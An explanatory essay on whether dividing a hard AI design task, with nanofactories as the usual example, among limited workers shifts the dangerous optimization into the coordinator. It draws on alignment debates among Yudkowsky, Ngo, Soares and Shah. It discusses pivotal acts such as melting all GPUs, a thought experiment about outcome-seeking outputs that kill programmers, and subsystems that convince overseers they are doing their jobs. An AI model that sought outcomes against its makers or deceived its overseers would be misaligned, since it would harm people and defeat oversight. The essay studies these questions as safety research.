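# Does Splitting a Design Task Move the Hard Optimization into the Coordinator?

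## Splitting a hard design task among limited AI systems

AI alignment is the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. In some alignment proposals, developers would split a very hard design task into small pieces, give each piece to an AI system too limited to do much harm, check the results and combine them. The usual test case is engineering molecular machines, a task well beyond present engineers. Critics object that a person or system must decide how to split the task and how the results fit together, and that this job contains the hard part of the design. If the critics are right, developers would still need a powerful and dangerous system to coordinate the work, which is what they were trying to avoid.

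The objection took shape in 2021 and 2022, largely in exchanges with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the field's most pessimistic writers. It is hard to understand without knowing why anyone in that debate wanted such a hard task done.

### Pivotal acts

The reason is a forecast about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can solve as wide a range of problems as people can. Yudkowsky gave it in a September 2021 conversation, later released as a transcript, with Richard Ngo, a more hopeful alignment researcher. He expected that, at best, only a very few actors would have AGI for the first three months to two years. After that, too many would have it, and one of them would make it powerful enough to destroy the world. On this view, whoever has AGI first must use it within that period to prevent this. An action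 that does so is called a pivotal act.

Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, defines the term more widely, as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. To keep the term from being stretched, the entry excludes curing cancer, proving the Riemann Hypothesis, and making a billion dollars on the stock market, because AI development would carry on afterwards much as before. Copying fifty human researchers into computers and running them ten thousand times faster would count, because they could do decades or centuries of unhurried work on alignment while their competitors had far less time. The debate about divided design tasks mostly needs a narrower sense, in which a pivotal act is an action large enough to end the period when someone could destroy the world with AI. Some people also use the term more loosely. *“Pivotal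 Acts” means something specific* suggests that most people picked it up from context, many of them after MIRI released its 2021 conversations, and never read the definition.

Yudkowsky's stock example of a pivotal act was to build self-replicating nanosystems that work in the open air and use them only to melt all GPUs, the chips on which developers train and run AI. He did not propose doing this, because he thought far too many details would have to go right for such machines to cope with the full complexity of the outside world. He had another act in mind that would be easier to align, but he did not name it because it was also politically unacceptable. He used the GPU example to show roughly how much power a pivotal act takes, and it had the side benefit that he could tell anyone who was outraged that it was not his plan.

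Nanosystems are machines with working parts on the scale of molecules. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* relays a description by Eric Drexler, who first championed the idea, of programmable "nanofactories" that are desktop-sized or larger. Tiny gearboxes and motors inside them would guide reactive molecules into position to build an object from a data file, as a 3D printer does at a coarser scale. Nobody has built one, and *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* reports that scientists are extremely sceptical of Drexler's designs for the assembler. That scepticism matters to anyone who means to carry out the plan, but it matters less for the question of dividing the work, which needs only a design task that present engineers cannot do and whose solution would be decisive.

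Ngo looked several times for an easier alternative, suggesting systems that only prove theorems, or that do science with little self-awareness or persistence. Yudkowsky granted that some of these might be less dangerous, but kept asking what anyone would do with them. He told Ngo that if a rock could save the world, he could supply "a very safe rock". Arbital makes the same point about Google Maps, which is perfectly safe but no use for that purpose.

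Yudkowsky made the general argument in "AGI Ruin" (June 2022), a long list of reasons why he expects AGI to kill everyone. Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, quotes the passage. A weak pivotal act would prevent every other AGI from being built, and an AI too weak to be dangerous could perform it, but people could not perform it today. Yudkowsky argued that no such act exists. In his view, stopping all the other developers takes a great deal of power, because they do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as whoever tries to stop them. If human thinking were enough, people could do it now. Since they can't, they must rely on a system that works out things they were nowhere near working out themselves, and such a system would be too capable for weakness to make it safe.

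This is a plausibility argument, backed by the failure of people in the field to name a counterexample. It also barely covers one case, in which people could do what they cannot do today by using many weak systems rather than a single system that outthinks them. Each system might be fast and inexpensive to run, and their combined work might be strong even though no part of it is. Critch agrees with Yudkowsky about weak acts but proposed that many states and companies each carry out part of the change. His example was a far more secure internet together with a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters that would shut down hardware running rogue AI. Yudkowsky answered that the scheme sounded less frightening only because it was vague. Critch's scheme divides up the political action. Somebody still has to do the difficult engineering, which the proposal below divides.

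### The proposal

Drexler wrote a report on how to get superintelligent problem-solving safely. According to a summary by the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, it suggests building systems for fairly broad domains, such as engineering design, by combining specialised problem-solvers in well-defined ways. Drexler has since argued for "open agencies", in which people give guidance and delegate planning and implementation to AI systems, as an alternative to a single opaque agent.

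A subtask is a piece of the design task that someone can state, solve and check with limited knowledge of the rest. A worker is a person or system that solves one subtask without being responsible for the whole. The coordinator chooses the subtasks, assigns them and combines the results. It may be a person, a program, an AI model or a procedure that several of these share. The alternative to splitting the task is direct search, which looks for a complete design in one process.

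A worker may be limited in what it knows or in how long it can work on a task. In his transcript with Yudkowsky, Ngo imagines an agent that has learned to do experiments lasting a few hours or days. It is very good at finding patterns in the data, but after a week or a month it forgets what it is doing. Yudkowsky says he would use such limits himself, among other tactics, but he does not think that all such tactics together would make a pivotal act safe.

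Much of the proposal's appeal is that people could check each piece of the design. Arbital describes an extreme case in which an untrusted AI sits in a sealed box and may output only proofs of theorems chosen beforehand. A simple program verifies each proof, so nobody has to trust the AI. But nobody knows how to save the world by learning that certain theorems are provable. Those who would divide a design task hope to check each piece nearly as strictly and still produce something as useful as a nanofactory.

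### A microscope in four parts

To see what the coordinator does, suppose a team wants a digital microscope that can separate details one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) apart across a field of view one millimetre wide. The coordinator is the lead engineer.

She begins by choosing the subtasks: optics, sensor, software and housing. Other divisions are possible, though this one looks obvious because companies sell lenses and sensors separately. She could, for instance, have combined the lens and software into one subtask and let the software correct the distortions of a cheaper lens.

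Next she specifies what each part must do. The smallest detail a lens can separate is about 0.61 λ/NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens takes in. With green light of 0.55 micrometres, separating one-micrometre detail requires an NA of about 0.34. If the lens magnifies ten times, that detail covers ten micrometres on the sensor. The sensor needs two pixels across it, so the pixels can be no larger than five micrometres, and spanning the field takes 2,000 of them in a row. These figures are part of the interface, the agreed conditions under which separately made parts fit together. The interface also includes the screw thread between lens and housing and the file format in which the sensor sends its picture to the software.

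Then she assigns the work, deciding who gets which piece and how much each worker needs to know. The lens designer doesn't need to know the file format. When his drawing arrives, she checks it with a program that traces rays of light through the glass. The check takes minutes, though the design took weeks, and she can run it without knowing how he arrived at the shape.

When she combines the four parts, the picture is sharp for ten minutes and then blurs. Every part meets its specification, but the sensor heats the aluminium arm that holds the lens over the specimen. Aluminium expands by about 23 millionths of its length per degree Celsius, so a 100-millimetre arm grows by 2.3 micrometres per degree. At this aperture, the lens keeps only a slice about five micrometres deep (λ/NA²) in focus, so two degrees of warming shift the focus by nearly that much.

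So she has to revise. She can ask for a cooler and perhaps slower sensor, or have the arm made of Invar, an alloy that expands about a twentieth as much. She can also add a motor and have the software refocus every minute. Each remedy reopens a different worker's finished job, and to choose among them she must know something about all four. With any of them, she must also add a line about heat to the specification, which nobody had thought to include, and repeat part of the cycle.

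The blur is an example of coupling, which means that the best choice for one part depends on the choices made for others. The screw thread involves hardly any coupling, because almost any thread will work if both sides use the same one. Pixel size and magnification are closely coupled, but by a simple rule. A pixel can be at most half the magnification times the smallest detail, so eight-micrometre pixels would need a magnification of at least sixteen. Once the lead engineer sets the magnification at ten and the pixel size at five micrometres, the lens designer and the sensor designer can work without speaking to each other. By writing these values into the interface, she has already done part of the design, because she has ruled out every other combination, including some that might have been cheaper or better.

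Dividing up the design of a microscope is not very hard. Generations of instrument makers have learned where to split it, and a mistake about heat delays the team by a week. A nanofactory would have vastly more parts, no design tradition to draw on, and couplings between parts that nobody has yet discovered.

### The relocation claim

In this debate, optimizing means searching a large space of possibilities for one that scores high on some measure. The relocation claim is that dividing a task moves the hard optimization into the coordinator rather than removing it. On this view, a coordinator good enough for the task must be about as powerful an optimizer as a system that solves it directly, and an optimizer that powerful is dangerous by default, even if it is called a coordinator.

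This argument has two premises. The capability premise is that a coordinator good enough for the task must be about as powerful an optimizer as a direct solver. The danger premise is that an optimizer that powerful is dangerous by default. Either premise could be true without the other, so it is a mistake to accept or reject them together, as people tend to do.

If only the danger premise holds, powerful optimizers are as deadly as Yudkowsky fears, but the plan doesn't need one. The microscope's lead engineer could not have designed the lens herself, but she managed with a ray-tracing program, a prototype and the freedom to try again. Perhaps a coordinator of modest ability could manage much harder tasks in the same way.

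In the opposite case, the coordinator has to be extremely capable but is not dangerous. Whether this is possible depends on what the capability consists of and where it came from. Yudkowsky calls the dangerous ingredient consequentialism. In philosophy the word refers to a family of ethical theories, but in this debate a system or plan is consequentialist if some process selected it for the outcomes it leads to. In the transcript by Ngo and Yudkowsky, he gives the example of a person who gets food in one environment and, when moved to a very different one, gets food again. Since different starting points lead to the same result, something inside the person must in effect be searching for actions that end in food. He worries about a machine that searches this way over actions in the real world and finds some that its makers would never have approved.

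How developers train a coordinator may affect whether it is dangerous. Outcome-based training rewards a system for final results, so the coordinator would get its reward if the microscope resolved one micrometre, regardless of how it managed the project. Process-based training rewards each step that a supervisor approves, such as a proposed division of the task or a change to an interface. If process-based training could produce a strong enough coordinator that did not pursue outcomes of its own, the capability premise could be true and the danger premise false.

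Yudkowsky thinks ability and danger may be separable in some domains. He told Ngo that a superhuman prover of formal theorems could plausibly be much easier to build if it did not also have to be an agent with goals. He doubted whether anything similar holds for work that could save the world, and every example of such work he could think of seemed much more problematic.

The objection depends on both premises, so a defender of the plan can answer it by refuting either one. That wouldn't show that the plan works. The checks might still pass a part with a flaw that nobody thought to test for, as they did with the warm sensor, and in a nanofactory such a flaw could do much more harm than a week's delay.

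## The argument that the coordinator inherits the hard part

Parts of the relocation claim appear in several places in the 2021 and 2022 exchanges, mostly in Yudkowsky's answers to questions about something else. No single exchange states the whole claim, so anyone who wants to test the argument has to put it together first.

Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, came closest to stating the full argument. In a survey of other people's alignment plans, he answered Drexler's idea of building AI out of separate services with a dilemma. Either the services miss whatever makes intelligence powerful and are too weak to matter, or one of them ends up with enough general intelligence to pose the entire alignment problem by itself. Soares doesn't specify which service that would be, whereas the relocation claim is that it would be the coordinator.

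In a note at the start of his transcript with Ngo, Yudkowsky asks readers not to report anything in the transcript as his main idea, and to write simply that he replied this or that. He chooses what to argue according to where the other person is stuck, and Ngo was mostly stuck on whether a single AI could be very intelligent without being dangerous. Ngo came close to discussing divided work when he suggested that people could fill in the gaps for less general AIs, but Yudkowsky returned to the single AI in his answer. Applying his replies to a coordinator with many limited workers therefore takes them beyond the case he was discussing, and he might not accept the result.

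With that caution, the argument goes like this:

1. Very few possible designs would work, so any process that finds one is performing a strong search for outcomes.
2. Splitting the task doesn't change this, because the finished design has to be just as good.
3. The workers don't supply the search, since each knows only its own subtask, so the coordinator must.
4. To supply it, the coordinator needs abilities that span all the subtasks, which makes it about as powerful an optimizer as a direct solver.
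5. An optimizer that powerful is dangerous by default.

The first four steps make up the capability premise, and the last is the danger premise. Yudkowsky and Soares give reasons for most of the argument, but neither directly defends the inference from limited workers to a powerful coordinator.

### The work and the system

Support for the opening step comes from an exchange on 8 September 2021, the second day of the conversation. Ngo had pointed out that the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, recognises objects without searching for ways to get anything done. He asked why a planning system couldn't produce plans in a similar way. Yudkowsky replied that this was asking for "nonwet water", because the work itself is consequentialist, whatever system does it. In his view, a plan is a path through time, and people prefer one plan to another because of where it leads,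 so someone with no preference among outcomes would have no reason to choose a plan over random movement.

To separate the idea from anything mental, he had earlier asked people to imagine a malfunctioning time machine that emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips. The machine has no thoughts or wishes, but it may still emit an output that kills the programmers if their deaths would lead to more paperclips. He got the idea from his own unpublished story about time travel, in which the paradox kills the people who built the time machine because otherwise they would not have let the traveller go back.

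A few days later, Soares wrote notes on the conversation and asked what a plan must contain to work. He imagined instructions for founding a Silicon Valley startup that succeed virtually every time someone follows them. They would have to explain how to recognise and respond to competitors, and how to get back on course after a setback. Soares finds such a plan frightening regardless of who or what wrote it, because the same methods for staying on course could serve any goal. He expected readers to object that nobody would write the whole plan in advance, and answered that an AI that replans as it goes, or a loop in which an AI and people replan together, still counts as a plan in this sense if it works.

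That answer is the best support for the second step. A lead engineer who hands out subtasks to AI workers, looks at the results and revises the specification is running this kind of loop. If the loop reliably ends in a working nanofactory, it has selected for that outcome, no matter how many people and programs took part.

Soares adds that a plan can't work if its steps keep undoing one another. His example is a plan to trade five oranges for two apples and then the two apples for four oranges, which loses an orange. Projects with many workers are prone to this problem, as happened with the microscope's warm sensor. Something has to keep the pieces from undoing one another, and workers who know nothing of each other's jobs can't be relied on to do it.

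Soares says the argument is supposed to feel almost tautological, and it does. Almost no arrangements of atoms are nanofactories, so a process that keeps producing nanofactories must be favouring them somehow. Because the claim is so close to a tautology, we can infer very little from it about how the process is organised. It would be equally true if one brilliant mind did all the searching, if a thousand people each did a little, or if most of the search consisted of building things and seeing which ones broke.

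### One set of patterns for many subproblems

On the same day, Ngo asked why training should tend to produce strong general intelligences rather than other systems that score equally well. He meant training by methods like gradient descent, which improves a neural network through many small adjustments. Yudkowsky first said that it depends on how hard one optimizes, and that many systems trained this way are nowhere near superintelligent. He then argued that some problems are hard because they contain a great many subproblems, and that an easy way to solve them all is to use related patterns that carry over from one subproblem to the next. A search is likely to find such patterns before it finds a separate solution for every subproblem.

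Three days earlier, he had illustrated this with the example of a system trained to drive red cars very well, which would also have some idea how to drive blue ones because the two skills are nearly the same. He also pointed out that people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet they can design cars. In 2008 he had debated the economist Robin Hanson, who, by Yudkowsky's account, expected AI to need separate training in many specific domains. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, later managed a wide range of tasks with a fairly simple architecture. In his second conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky returned to the subject and said that the human brain can generalize so widely because the coherence in it is simple, even though the brain is large.

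Ngo replied that there is also a bias in the other direction, because people tend to lump human abilities together when they don't know how those abilities work. Yudkowsky agreed that someone who knew nothing of eyes and ears would probably assume that any sentient creature must both see and hear. So abilities going together in people is weak evidence that they must go together in machines, and the argument has to rest on what the subproblems have in common. Yudkowsky said he had not found a way to explain this to people, and thought they might have to work through exercises that he didn't know how to write.

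Even if he is right, his argument is about a system that has to solve all the subproblems, and no worker has to do that once the task is divided. Developers could train one worker only on lenses and another only on sensors, and neither would gain anything from a pattern that covers both. The coordinator deals with every subtask, so if the pressure towards general patterns survives the division, it would most likely act on the coordinator. This is probably the best reason in the dialogue for thinking that the coordinator inherits the hard part.

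But dealing with a subtask requires much less than solving it. The microscope's lead engineer had to know roughly what a lens designer can deliver, but not how to shape the glass. Stating problems and comparing answers across four fields may take far less knowledge than solving the problems. How much less depends on the task, and Yudkowsky's argument about general patterns doesn't settle it.

Developers could also bring the generality back by accident, because training one model on every subtask and running a thousand copies may be cheaper than training a thousand specialists. The workers would then be general systems with narrow assignments, and the powerful search could happen inside them even if the coordinator were a checklist.

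MIRI's discussion of how a system can trust its own subsystems gives another reason to look inside the workers. When people design every part explicitly, or an AI explicitly sets up every subgoal, delegation may not be very difficult. At some point, though, they have split the problem as far as they know how and must rely on trial and error for the rest. That trial and error is a search within a part. MIRI worries that a subsystem meant to do a job might instead be good at convincing the larger system that it is doing the job. This fits Soares's dilemma well but the relocation claim less well, because here the hard optimization has ended up in a worker.

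### A theorem-prover and its outer framework

Yudkowsky came closest to describing a coordinator when discussing mathematics on the first day. He imagined that proving the ABC conjecture, a problem about whole numbers, would save the world. Someone might then try to build a shallow mathematician that memorised huge numbers of relatively simple patterns by practising against itself, and used memory and deep search to make up for its lack of understanding. He wasn't sure this would work, but his model of intelligence did not rule it out.

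Human mathematicians have goals, and prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. Yudkowsky thought the shallow mathematician would still need an outer framework like AlphaZero's to direct its search. But he allowed that this framework might be powerful enough without being able to reason about itself.

AlphaZero is a program by the AI company DeepMind that plays chess, shogi and Go, and it shows how simple a framework of this kind can be. A neural network looks at a position, estimates who will win, and rates the possible moves. Around the network runs a fixed procedure that decides which line of play to examine next. It gives each move a score:

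Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result so far of the lines that begin with the move, and P is the network's rating of the move. N counts how often the search has visited the position, n counts how often it has tried this move, and c sets how much the search explores. The procedure follows the move with the highest score, records the network's evaluation of the new position, and starts again. Moves that the network rates highly are tried early. As n grows, the bonus shrinks, and the search tries other moves unless the results have been good.

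In a theorem-prover, the positions would be half-finished proofs and the moves would be steps of reasoning. The network would be the worker, suggesting steps, and the procedure would be the coordinator, choosing which half-finished proof to spend more effort on. The coordinator's only information about mathematics would come from the network's ratings and the results of earlier attempts. Together they could search very powerfully, although the procedure would not be a powerful optimizer on its own.

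Yudkowsky conceded less than this. He said the framework need not be reflective, which leaves open how capable it must be. Later that day he said a prover with a shallow network for recognising patterns and the "search factored out" would plausibly be slower to generalize to taking over the world. He immediately warned that this was no general recipe for safe systems. Still, the arrangement he described closely resembles the one that defenders of divided work want.

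The concession may not extend to engineering. A formal proof has an exact goal and a list of permitted moves, and a simple program can check each step, so the framework doesn't have to judge whether a step is sound. In science, people have to understand and judge the results. Yudkowsky added that a scientist must form hypotheses about the real world and often devise experiments, which means searching for a set-up whose consequences will distinguish one hypothesis from another. A coordinator that chose experiments for a nanotechnology project would therefore be searching through real-world actions on the basis of their effects, which is the kind of search that worries him.

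Ngo then asked how designing nanotechnology differs from predicting how proteins fold, which DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 could already do. The answer matters a great deal for dividing the work, and Yudkowsky agreed that much might depend on it. If designing protein factories that build nanofactories that build nanomachines took the same kind of thinking as protein folding, he said, people could perhaps do it safely with an AlphaFold 3, which did not exist in 2021. He believed the job required other kinds of thinking, though he did not say what they were. He said anyone with a specific theory of why there was no nanoengineering AI yet would see that they were needed.

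That leaves room for the plan to work. If most of a nanofactory's design consisted of subtasks like protein folding and the rest were routine bookkeeping, a coordinator might not need to be much cleverer than AlphaZero's formula. Yudkowsky said that a nanoengineering system built from many shallow patterns, which never understood the larger picture that includes people, was among the more plausible "miracles" anyone could specify in advance. He would not plan on it, because he expected otherwise.

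### Yudkowsky's reply to Shah

Yudkowsky stated the danger premise most bluntly in an email of 6 November 2021, which appears in Shah and Yudkowsky. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, had sent him and Ngo a draft summary of their debate to check before it went into the Alignment Newsletter. In the draft, Ngo suggests that people might save the world with narrow AI systems that do better alignment research, and Yudkowsky calls this plausible but unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that it was not plausible at all. He said such systems are dangerous "in virtue of the lethally powerful work they are doing", regardless of how they do it. Asking for safely weak systems that can do tasks strong enough to save the world, he said, is "almost everywhere" asking for nonwet water again.

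Shah pointed out that this sat awkwardly with the remark about plausible miracles, and guessed that the idea was still a miracle, only a likelier one than most. He offered a milder wording, that AI systems which help alignment research enough to make a difference are almost certainly already dangerous. (His own reasons for more optimism bear on whether a capable coordinator could have safe aims.)

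The reply rules out defending the coordinator on the grounds that its outputs look dull, just a list of jobs, some dimensions and perhaps a file format. Ngo had tried a similar defence when he asked about systems that give only a short, high-level description of a plan. Yudkowsky answered that he could write a very safe program of that sort himself, one that printed a message telling Ngo to go and save the world. It would be safe because the message took no effort to think of and helped nobody. In his view, the danger depends on how hard a system has to work to come up with a plan, however short the plan is. If humanity needed only a few pages of specifications to build a working nanofactory, whoever could write those pages would have to understand an enormous amount.

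The email reply concerns systems whose work is powerful enough to save the world. In a divided project, the whole arrangement does that work, and each worker presumably does not. Whether the coordinator does is in dispute, and the reply can't show that it does. Someone who quotes the reply to prove that coordinators are dangerous has already assumed the capability premise.

Yudkowsky also complained to Shah that people stay optimistic about AGI by describing it too abstractly. They picture a helpful AI supplying recipes for nanotechnology when asked how powerful it is, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it is. In his concrete example, a superintelligence writes megabytes of instructions that tiny manipulators repeat to lay trillions of atoms in place, and no human can check what all the instructions are for. Defenders of divided work could easily make the same mistake about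 a coordinator, picturing a project manager with a checklist when the question is safety and the finished nanofactory when the question is power.

Shah said he had the same trouble with the stories that end in disaster. He could picture a misaligned AI designing a pathogen, but not how people came to build that AI or why it was so badly misaligned. The relocation claim has a similar gap, since these exchanges contain no example of a decision in a nanofactory project that takes superhuman ability and that the coordinator can't delegate to a worker. Supporters of the claim would be more convincing if they could point to one.

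### From the whole process to one component

The argument's weak point is its step from the whole process to one component. The work-and-system passage supports the conclusion that the process as a whole performs a strong search. To reach the relocation claim, the argument assumes that the coordinator must be doing the searching because the workers are too limited to do it. But a process can search powerfully even when none of its components does.

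Suppose one of the 1,048,576 joints in a buried cable is broken. A technician tests the cable at its midpoint to learn which half contains the break, then tests the midpoint of that half, and so on. She finds the broken joint after twenty tests, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Each test just halves the list of candidates, and the coordinator contributes only the rule "go to the middle". The rule works because the joints lie in a row, so one test can eliminate half of them. If the cable failed only when some unknown combination of joints got wet, the rule would be useless, and the technician would need either a very good theory or a great many tests.

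Yudkowsky gave examples of his own, though for another purpose. When Ngo asked where in a cat the consequentialism is, Yudkowsky answered that it is scattered about. A cat that misses a mouse gets small adjustments all over its brain. Because of that history, the adjusted pieces all help it catch a mouse later, though perhaps none of them is searching for anything at that moment. He warned that someone could inspect every neuron for consequentialism and fail to find it. In his arithmetic example, a long chain of reasoning ends in a statement that is true of the numbers because each step obeys a local rule, although nothing in the reasoner's head can check each statement against every number.

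People who want to divide a design task hope that interfaces can act as the local rules, so that parts which obey them add up to a machine that works. Yudkowsky's examples show that this is possible in principle. They also reveal a problem for the plan, because finding every component harmless proves little about the whole. For example, a cat is dangerous to a mouse even though none of its neurons is dangerous on its own.

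In their second conversation, Yudkowsky and Ngo discussed a similar mistake. In 2008 Yudkowsky had focused on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own ability to improve itself. AI then became much more capable in a more boring way, through deep learning and far more computing power. Yudkowsky didn't think his argument had been wrong about recursive self-improvement, only that something else had happened first. He distinguished a wrong argument about the right subject from a correct argument about the wrong subject. Ngo replied that the second kind becomes incorrect once it relies on the unstated premise that nothing else will intervene, and Yudkowsky accepted that. The argument about the work is a good argument about processes, though people who adopt it uncritically may take it to be about coordinators. It needs an extra premise before it supports a conclusion about any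 one component.

A defender can supply that premise by asking what would happen if the specifications were different. If the lead engineer had asked for the wrong magnification, the lens designer would have delivered an equally good lens, but the microscope would not have worked. The workers make parts that meet whatever specifications they get. So whether flawless parts add up to a working nanofactory must depend on the specifications, which the coordinator writes.

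This is a good argument that everything depends on the coordinator's choices, but it does not show that those choices are hard to make. In the cable example, everything also depends on where the technician tests, yet she needs no insight to decide. A coordinator can copy a division of labour that earlier engineers worked out, or try a specification, watch the assembled machine fail and try another. In the second case, much of the selection comes from testing rather than from the coordinator's insight.

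The defender's best answer is that these methods won't work for a nanofactory, because there is no tradition to copy and failed trials can do too much harm. Evolution is a powerful search without a clever component, but it lacks foresight, and animals die as a result. Yudkowsky made the point in a 2007 essay that a commenter quotes beneath Ngo and Yudkowsky's transcript: natural selection is in a sense a way of reasoning about consequences, but it works only by waiting for the actual consequences. He also believes that people must get certain dangerous steps right on the first try. If failures would be too harmful, something has to foresee them. Foreseeing how a million parts will interact requires a model of the whole machine, and the coordinator is the natural place for that model.

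With this addition the inference is reasonable, but it now depends on how many of the couplings engineers already understand, how well they can test a design before building it, and how much damage a failed attempt does. A critic would have to establish these facts for nanofactories, and the dialogue mostly assumes them.

The word "coordinator" can also mean either the lead engineer or everyone who divides up the work. Suppose the lead engineer splits a project among four deputies, each deputy splits their quarter in four, and so on for ten rounds. That makes about a million subtasks and about 350,000 people or programs doing the dividing, none of whom has handled more than four pieces. If all of them together count as the coordinator, it is easy to believe that the coordinator is as capable as a direct solver. But that coordinator is a vast organisation with written specifications at every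 level, and Yudkowsky's time machine doesn't show that such an organisation would be dangerous in the way a single superhuman planner would be. If only the lead engineer counts, the comparison with a single planner is apt, but it's no longer clear that she has to be exceptionally capable. The argument doesn't show that any one thing is both capable and dangerous if "coordinator" means the whole organisation in the claim about capability and the lead engineer in the claim about danger.

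## Choosing the subtasks

The coordinator has to divide the design into subtasks before anyone can work on them. A modest coordinator can do this if a good division is easy to find. But if finding one takes as much search as designing the whole thing, the relocation claim is right about this part of the job. We can count the search steps each case takes in an invented problem. Real engineering is much messier, so the counts only illustrate what the amount of search depends on and are not an estimate for a nanofactory.

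### Twelve decisions with ten options each

Suppose a design takes twelve decisions in a row, each with ten options, and only one sequence of decisions works. Direct search may have to try all 10¹² sequences. A computer that tries a million per second would need about 11.6 days to try them all.

Now suppose someone tells the team exactly what the unfinished design should look like after three, six and nine decisions. These descriptions, or milestones, split the work into four stretches of three decisions each. A worker on one stretch has only 10³ sequences to try, so the whole job takes at most 4,000 tries, which the same computer finishes in a fraction of a second.

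That count omits the work of choosing the milestones. If every sequence of decisions leads to a different unfinished design, nine decisions can produce a billion designs. Whoever picks the right one has in effect already made nine of the twelve decisions. The workers finish quickly only because someone did most of the selecting before they started, so this case is the strongest support for the relocation claim. In most engineering, many routes lead to the same milestone, so choosing it settles much less. When the microscope's lead engineer asked for a magnification of ten, the lens designer still had weeks of work to do on the shape of the glass.

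A coordinator usually won't know the right milestones, but may be able to list some candidates. Suppose each milestone has M candidates, one of which is right. The amount of search required then depends on what the team can learn as it works.

Suppose the team can recognise a right milestone when it reaches one. It works through the candidates for the first milestone, which takes at most M searches of 10³ tries, then keeps the right one and moves on to the next list. Including the last stretch, the total is at most 3M × 10³ + 10³ tries, or 301,000 when M is 100. The coordinator supplies at most 300 candidates, and the workers do the rest. If the team's test works on any unfinished design, not only the listed ones, the team doesn't need the lists. It can try all thousand ways of making the first three decisions, keep the one that passes, and continue from there, which again takes 4,000 tries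 in total.

The search takes far more tries if the team can't tell whether a milestone was right until the whole design is finished. There are M³ ways to choose one candidate from each list, and trying each of these from scratch takes M³ × 4 × 10³ tries, or four billion when M is 100. Direct search would still take 250 times as many. But the number of tries grows with the cube of M, so once M is above about 630, dividing the task takes more tries than direct search.

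The team can avoid much of this work by keeping its results. Once a worker has found a way from one particular milestone to another, nobody needs to look for it again. With M candidates for each milestone, there are M stretches from the start to the first milestone, M² from the first to the second, M² from the second to the third, and M from the third to the end. At 10³ tries per stretch, that makes (2M² + 2M) × 10³ tries, or about 20 million when M is 100. Dividing the task takes fewer tries than direct search until M is above about 22,000.

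| Candidates per milestone | Right milestone recognisable | Results stored and reused | Every combination tried afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31,000 | 220,000 | 4 million |
| 100 | 301,000 | 20.2 million | 4 billion |
| 1,000 | about 3 million | about 2 billion | 4 trillion |

Direct search takes a trillion tries, so it loses to every entry except the last one in the bottom row.

Storing results works only if a solved stretch stays solved whatever happens in the others. In the microscope, it didn't, because the arm holding the lens was fine only until the sensor warmed it. If the stretches affect each other enough in this way, the team is back to trying every combination. The figure for stored results also excludes the final tests. A hundred candidates for each of three milestones can give a million complete designs, and the team may have to test many of them to find the one that works.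 On a computer, a million tests add little to 20 million tries, but if each test means building a prototype, the tests would account for nearly the whole cost.

### When the relocation claim comes true

In this model, the relocation claim holds when the coordinator knows too little to shorten the lists, nothing reveals a wrong milestone before the end, and the stretches are so closely coupled that nobody can reuse a solved one. Choosing the division then takes as much work as the division saves. Changing any one of these conditions can prevent this. With a thousand candidates per milestone, for example, trying everything afresh takes four times as long as direct search, but a reliable test at each milestone cuts that time by a factor of more than a million. Software teams often have a partial test of this kind, because they can run each piece of a program as they write it.

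Even when all three conditions hold, a simple loop could work through every combination of milestones. The capability premise therefore also depends on the loop being too slow to run on a real task, so that the coordinator has to shorten the lists by understanding the problem.

A little understanding can greatly shorten the search. If the team has to try every combination from scratch, cutting each list from a thousand candidates to a hundred makes the search a thousand times shorter. The source of that understanding isn't part of the model. It could be a superhuman planner, but it could also be earlier projects or a few cheap experiments, if a nanofactory team had any to draw on.

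### What planning theory proves

Researchers on AI planning (writing programs that find sequences of actions to reach a goal) studied the same trade-off decades ago to make their programs faster. Korf (1987), in *Planning as Search*, treated subgoals and simplified versions of a problem as knowledge that a program can use to search less. With good subgoals, the difficulty depends mainly on how far apart they are, since the program only has to search from one to the next. Korf also found that a hierarchy of simplified versions can reduce the search from exponential to linear in the length of the solution. This is the same kind of saving as going from 10¹² tries to 4,000, and it too assumes that someone already has a suitable hierarchy.

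But working on one subgoal can mean temporarily undoing another. Korf (1985) studied the 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube, where the natural subgoals are to get each piece into place. Every known method had to disturb pieces already in place and restore them later. A coordinator who froze each finished part of such a problem would get stuck, even though every subgoal was correct.

Bacchus and Yang (1994), in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, worked out what happens when the hierarchy is imperfect. In their model, a program finds an abstract plan that ignores details, then refines it through several levels by filling the gaps between its steps. A travel plan might start as a list of flights and later gain the taxis to the airport. A hierarchy has the downward refinement property if, whenever a full solution exists, the program can turn every abstract plan into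 a full one without changing the abstract plan.

When that property holds, the hierarchical program has far fewer possibilities to search. For example, suppose each step has ten options, each gap is filled with three new steps, and there are three levels. The finished plan has 27 steps, so a direct search has 10²⁷ possibilities. The hierarchical program fills one gap at the top level, three at the next and nine at the last. That makes 13 searches of 10³ possibilities each, or 13,000 in total.

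However, Bacchus and Yang say that the property often fails in practice. They therefore gave each abstract plan a probability p that the program can refine it, and let B be the number of possible refinements of each plan. If p is 1, the program never backtracks and the full savings return. The search is also fast if p is below 1/B, because bad plans fail almost at once. It is slowest between these values, where the program refines many bad plans through several levels before they fail. There the amount of search rises by a factor that grows roughly as (pB)ⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of levels. With a hundred refinements per plan and a 50% chance that each plan can be refined, that factor is about 2,500 for three levels and about 300 million for six.

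B tends to be large, so the range below 1/B, where the search takes little work, is tiny. Real hierarchies with a low chance of refinement therefore usually fall into the bad range. In experiments with two hierarchical planners, ABSTRIPS and AbTweak, Bacchus and Yang found that abstraction sometimes made the search slower when many abstract plans could not be refined. They also found that a chance of success that rises from the abstract levels to the detailed ones usually helps, because the program is then less likely to fail just before the end. A coordinator should therefore try to settle the most doubtful questions first. The microscope's heat problem came up at the worst time, after all four parts were finished.

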